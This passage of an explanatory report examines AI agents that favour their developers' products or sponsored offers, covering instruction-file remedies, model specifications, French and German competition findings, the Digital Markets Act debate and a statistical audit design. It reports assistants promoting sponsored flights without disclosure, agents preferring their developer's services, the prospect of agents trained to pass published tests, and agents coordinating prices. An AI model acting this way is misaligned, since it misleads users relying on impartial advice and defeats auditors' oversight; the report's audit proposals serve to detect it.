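Thinking step by step helped slightly with replacements but not with concentration. In the shopping experiments, higher reasoning effort reduced position effects, but reasoning also made assistants more likely to recommend a sponsored flight to well-off users. Reasoning seems to help an agent compare options, but it is less reliable against a preference from training or an operator's instructions.

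Web search remains largely untested as a remedy, and the one small comparison so far was not encouraging.

### Fixing the suppliers in advance

A user who already knows which suppliers are acceptable can list them in the project's instruction file. For example, the user could instruct the agent to use Amazon for storage, login and messaging, and to ask before adding any other outside service.

The VIBench results suggest that such a list would have a large effect. Leaving a model's own developer off the list worked as well in agentic work as it had in single answers. Catal and colleagues found that the developer's share of the relevant files fell from 35% to 0.7%.

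Instructions about which supplier to use should cover the whole project. In VIBench, naming a supplier for only the first file did not reliably determine which supplier the agent chose for later files with unrelated jobs. A rule that mentions only storage may therefore let the agent choose who screens messages or translates text.

An automatic check is safer than relying on the agent to follow instructions. A company could search every code change for suppliers' library names and web addresses, as VIBench does, and reject any change that uses a supplier not on its approved list. It could also avoid giving the agent accounts or passwords for other suppliers' services.

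None of this helps the novice with the travel app, who doesn't know which databases exist. That user would do better to ask for a comparison table, which worked well against sponsored flights.

### What model developers promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) describes how the company wants its models to behave. One of its stated aims is to protect OpenAI "from legal and reputational harm", but models may not treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself.

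OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI's position on revenue has probably not changed.

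Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should consider legal, financial and reputational harm to the company, but should otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises users.

Rules about a model's goals may not prevent vertical integration bias. GPT-5.4 Mini could prefer OpenAI's services because its training included more examples of them, even if it isn't pursuing revenue. A rule that covered this case would have to limit the agent's choices themselves, for example by capping how far they may differ from those of control models.

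OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec, and it released test prompts alongside *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in 2025. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a test of whether its coding agents favour its own products, so for now outside benchmarks are the main evidence on whether the rules work.

Anthropic plans to keep Claude free of advertising, while OpenAI is expanding its advertising tests in ChatGPT. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Тестирование рекламы в ChatGPT*, the Russian edition of its page on the tests, lists the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea as the next countries for the tests. It also repeats OpenAI's promise that advertising does not affect ChatGPT's answers.

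Outsiders could test that promise by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, and tracking similar companies that don't advertise over the same period. If the advertiser's share of recommendations rose and the others' did not, that would be evidence against the promise. Finding no such difference would not rule out other arrangements, such as commissions on sales or a partner's privileged access to the agent.

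### The French recommendations

*AI agents* summarises the July 2026 opinion of the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority. The authority made six recommendations after a public consultation that drew about 40 contributions, most of which favoured keeping the current legal framework stable.

The authority wants regulators to enforce existing law fully and to try soft law, such as guidance, before binding rules. It says any new regulation should come from the EU. It asks competition authorities to watch large technology companies' investments in and partnerships with rival agent developers, as well as the criteria agents use to select, rank or recommend services. It also wants developers to have fair access to the marketplaces through which cloud companies distribute AI models.

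The authority also wants consumer regulators to make sure that people can compare offers, and state technical experts to study agents, including through pilot projects. It recommends that agents work with other companies' services, that users be able to take their data with them when they switch, and that no dominant company control the standards for shopping through agents.

The recommendation on selection criteria is the most relevant to biased picks, but it is only a call for vigilance and doesn't require developers to measure or publish how often their agents pick the developers' own products. Developers could disclose the rules in their system prompts and their contracts with partners, but they cannot list all the criteria a model uses, because they don't fully know them.

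Letting users take their data with them could matter more for agents than for search engines. In the search experiment, the effort of changing a setting hardly affected people's choices. But someone who leaves an agent after several years may lose its record of their preferences and past orders. Transferring that record makes switching easier, although it doesn't show users that their agent's picks were poor.

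Consumer law is another possible remedy, particularly when a supplier pays for a recommendation. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertising or payments for a higher ranking. It also treats hiding the commercial purpose of a message as misleading if doing so could affect a consumer's decision. An assistant that promotes a sponsored flight without mentioning the sponsorship, as many models did in the flight experiment, could well fall under these rules.

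The directive protects consumers, so it would not normally help a company whose coding agent chose a database. Its ban on undisclosed payments is also a poor fit for a developer that favours its own product, because no one has paid the developer.

### The debate over the Digital Markets Act

In comments to the French authority, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a non-profit research centre, described how the Digital Markets Act applies to AI. If a gatekeeper adds an AI feature to a service the Act already covers, the Act's duties extend to that feature. A standalone agent may fall outside the Act, however large it becomes, unless the Commission places it in an existing category such as search engines or virtual assistants.

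Google's agent could therefore face duties that ChatGPT does not. The Commission has opened a proceeding to make Google give other companies' AI services access to Android features comparable to what its own services get. In its first review of the Act, it also asked whether the list of covered services needs to change. The French authority suggested considering adding marketplaces that distribute AI models to that list. Adding them would help developers reach customers but would not regulate what their agents pick.

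If the Commission designated an agent, the Act's ban on self-preferencing could apply even when the agent makes only one recommendation, because the Act defines ranking to include cases in which a service presents only one result.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, argues for acting before the market settles. Colville, who makes its case, says that a company that treats users badly loses business while they can easily switch agents. That pressure would disappear if the built-in advantages of Google, Meta and Microsoft made one or two agents the way people shop, read the news and deal with government services. The owners could then charge merchants heavily, favour partners and use personal data to set each buyer's price. Colville's concern is also political, since the same companies would influence what people know and control their access to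 essential services.

ICLE argues that the market is still uncertain and that regulators are assuming AI will develop like earlier digital platforms, though the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Unlike a social network, an AI assistant gains little value for one person when more people use it. Companies' private data may matter less as other datasets grow. New firms continue to enter and raise money, and services are specialising instead of converging on one product. ICLE also argues that existing competition law can deal with tying and self-preferencing, as it did in cases against Microsoft and Google. Regulators who write rules too early could freeze the design of products that are still changing and misjudge which companies will have lasting power. ICLE acknowledges that waiting could also let harmful conduct take hold.

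The disagreement is mostly about how quickly users become locked in and how easily regulators could undo it. Investment in new firms is weak evidence here, because a well-funded newcomer can still fail to reach people who never reconsider their default. ChatGPT's success without such a default is stronger evidence for ICLE's position. But neither argument is a reason to avoid measuring bias. A regulator could require audits now and use the results to decide later whether agents need new rules.

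### The German cartel office's problem

On 8 December 2026, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, published a working paper on AI agents. According to *KI als Einkaufsberater* (Nicolas, 2026), the office sees a risk that a marketplace with its own shopping assistant will steer buyers to its own products. The office also notes that systematic self-preferencing is difficult to prove. An AI system can make different choices under identical conditions, so an accused company can point to cases in which its agent chose a rival.

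Repeating the test largely solves this problem, because enough runs show how often the agent picks its developer's product. Suppose that an agent picks the product at rate *a*, control models pick it at rate *c*, and the tester makes *n* independent runs of each. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly:

*margin = 1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n + c(1 − c)/n]*

If the true rates are 40% and 20%, a test with 25 runs of each could easily miss the bias, because the margin of error is about 25 percentage points and the difference is only 20. The margin falls to about 12 points with 100 runs of each and about six with 400. With 400, a few hundred conversations in which the agent chose a rival would not rebut a finding of bias, because the audit has already counted such cases.

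The runs need to cover many different tasks, because repeating one request 400 times would reveal little about the agent in general. VIBench likewise treats each project as a single observation when it calculates its margins of error, since files from one project tend to use the same supplier.

### A workable audit

A workable audit would use tasks that several suppliers can handle and give every agent the same request, files and budget. Some tasks should include prices and existing accounts, which VIBench leaves out. The tester would run each agent as customers get it, with its own harness and search tool, and use new accounts or fixed user profiles so that personal history doesn't affect the comparison. If a task includes a list of suppliers, the tester should rotate its order.

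The tester also needs to decide before the test which suppliers count as tied to which developer. These ties can change during a study, as OpenAI's ties with Microsoft did while Catal and colleagues were working on VIBench. A competition authority could ask for the contracts, including payment terms that outsiders don't know about.

The tester would next choose control models and then set a threshold in advance. Otherwise, the tester could see the results first and choose a limit that a particular company fails or passes. Suppose, for example, that an agent breaches the limit only if the lower end of its 95% interval exceeds ten points and its bias exceeds ten points with every possible combination of control models. The table applies this invented rule to the five VIBench models with the largest bias in agentic work. All figures are in percentage points.

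| Model | Bias | 95% interval | Range across sets of controls | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.2 | 33.7 to 44.4 | 29.6 to 53.6 | Yes |
| Nova Pro | 30.8 | 24.8 to 36.8 | 24.8 to 40.1 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 18.2 | 13.6 to 22.6 | 12.8 to 23.1 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.3 | 11.0 to 21.7 | 6.8 to 30.8 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.9 | 2.5 to 11.1 | 1.5 to 11.8 | No |

Gemini 2.5 Pro passes only because of the second condition. Its result depends on which control models the tester uses, and more runs would not change that. An audit with legal consequences would need more than three controls and an agreed way to choose them.

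Testing more agents also raises the chance of wrongly flagging an unbiased one. At the usual 5% error rate, a tester who checked seven unbiased agents for any difference from the controls would have about a 30% chance of flagging at least one (1 − 0.95^7). Catal and colleagues corrected for this, and an official audit should as well.

Developers could train their agents to behave well on a published test, so the auditor should keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. It should also repeat the audit after each major update. But a breach would show only that an agent favours its developer more than comparable models do. To find out whether users are worse off, the auditor would also need to apply an outcome test to the finished projects.

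The German office worries that agents from different companies could coordinate with one another. Testing for this would require putting several agents in the same simulated market and checking whether they charge more than when they can't communicate or observe one another. Running each agent alone many times would not reveal coordination, because it appears only when agents interact.

Cost should not prevent a basic audit. Zhang and colleagues collected more than 600,000 single responses for a little over $5,000. Auditing agents that build whole projects takes far more computing power per run, but it requires far fewer runs. These audits could sensibly start with the pilot projects that the French authority recommends.
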